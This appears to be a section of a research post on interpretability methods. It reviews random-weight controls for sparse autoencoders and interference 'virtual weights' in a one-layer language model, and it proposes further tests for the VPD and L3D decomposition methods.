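If a method gives equally readable results for a network that has learned nothing, readability can't be evidence of learned structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each dictionary entry from examples, then used the description to judge whether other texts had the right tokens marked. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random copies did noticeably worse in the smallest.

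The text itself probably explains much of this. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network keeps some of the regularities in its input, so an autoencoder can still find, for example, an entry for one particular word. Most entries from the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. Later layers of the trained networks had entries that responded to a wider range of tokens, but this did not raise their scores.

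Training also changes the features an autoencoder finds, even when the readability scores don't show it. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found very little similarity between how features relate to each other in trained models and how they do in randomized ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoders instead of the network. The paper trained autoencoders on language models including Gemma-2-2B, but fixed some of the autoencoders' directions at random values or kept them close to those values. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with normal ones.

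| Measure | Restricted | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single entries to concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions could still learn a good deal. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length could be perpendicular to that start. Even so, the small differences suggest these scores can't reliably identify a good dictionary.

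Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a method that reconstructs activations accurately has found the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, an autoencoder using batchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another autoencoder, which kept exactly 20 entries for every sample, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoder that kept exactly 20 entries found 43%, and the other three tested found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

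VPD trains its parts to work under random and adversarial masks, so it has to meet a stricter requirement than these autoencoders. Running it on a copy of its language model with random weights would still be a useful control. If it found equally sparse and readable parts there, researchers would have to explain its results for the trained model some other way.

### Affecting the output without helping

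A part can change a network's output without doing anything useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this using a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. They calculated the direct effect of each token or feature on each possible output and on other parts of the model. They call these effects virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately. There are about 331 million virtual weights, but they all pass through a vector of 256 numbers, so adjusting one disturbs others.

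Turner, Wu and Batson measured two things about each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is roughly how far the output distribution moves when they remove it, and its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises. If a virtual weight $w$ acts on the logit of token $j$, its effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is how active the source is and $p_j$ is the token's probability. If the source always has an activity of 1, a virtual weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A virtual weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, nearly 300 times as much. This would also be a good way to rank the logits that a subnetwork affects, because it keeps improbable tokens from dominating the list.

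A token's largest virtual weight can be a connection with no useful function. The clearest example is the token "IN", which appears in words written in capitals, such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", most of which favour sensible endings in capitals.

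In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful, although many of the effects were too small to measure reliably. In total, the helpful weights did about 13 times as much good as the harmful ones did harm. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness is a good guide to function only at the top of the ranking.

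VPD and L3D both compare a network's outputs with its original outputs or with each other, so they measure something closer to effectiveness than to helpfulness. This is reasonable for predicting what a network will do, since a harmful part is as real as a helpful one, but it doesn't show that the network learned a part because it is useful. Researchers could test this for VPD by removing its parts one at a time and measuring the change in loss, since it has far fewer parts than there are virtual weights in Turner, Wu and Batson's model.

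Turner, Wu and Batson also expect interference in the connections between VPD's parts. This matters most for explanations based on the strength of those connections, such as the account of "it is" and "there is". The account of how the model attends to recent tokens is safer, because Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the parts and saw attention to those tokens fall.

Removing interference didn't make the one-layer model simple. Turner, Wu and Batson could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only 0.01, but about 100 million weights remained. They suspect that describing the model in terms of different directions would help more.

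In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues had already used gradients between neighbouring layers to look for activation directions that interact with few others. Compared with principal component analysis, their method gave sparser interactions in a network that did modular addition and in an image classifier, but it did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability in language models. L3D's success on toy models may therefore not carry over to language models either.

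### Tests that L3D still needs

For their two real networks, Chrisman and colleagues report reconstruction errors, activation fractions and lists of top samples with affected logits. These results address only reconstruction and readability, without a random control. L3D also uses the batchTopK rule that did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. That test was harder in one respect, because it had 32 times as many features as dimensions, while L3D looked for 100 directions among hundreds of thousands of weights. Still, the test shows that reconstructing 84% of the gradients' squared length, as L3D did for the language model, doesn't guarantee that the subnetworks are the right ones.

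Researchers could start by repeating L3D with several seeds, which would be simple because both networks are small. They could also double the number of subnetworks to 200 and halve $k$ to 0.05, so that L3D still keeps an average of 10 per text. If the five subnetworks for "not" became ten, L3D would probably be splitting one mechanism, but if there were still five, the model might really have several.

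Running L3D on a version of TinyStories-8M with random weights would show how much of the subnetworks' readability comes from the stories themselves rather than from what the model learned. Many of the top texts for L3D's subnetworks end in the same one or two words, and a random network might group texts this way too. But it would not have learned to predict "you" after "Thank", so the affected logits should help to distinguish the trained network from the random one.

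For MobileNetV3-Small, the obvious check is to rank ImageNet photographs as well as those from CIFAR-100. The network was trained on ImageNet, so its labels would fit the images, and a subnetwork that responds to whales should do so in both datasets.

VPD's adversarial test doesn't transfer directly to L3D, because an L3D subnetwork has no fixed amount to remove. Researchers could instead take small steps along the subnetworks that L3D doesn't select for a text, and search for the combination of steps that changes the output most. Some change is likely because subnetworks overlap, so they would need to compare the result with the effect of equally large steps in random directions.
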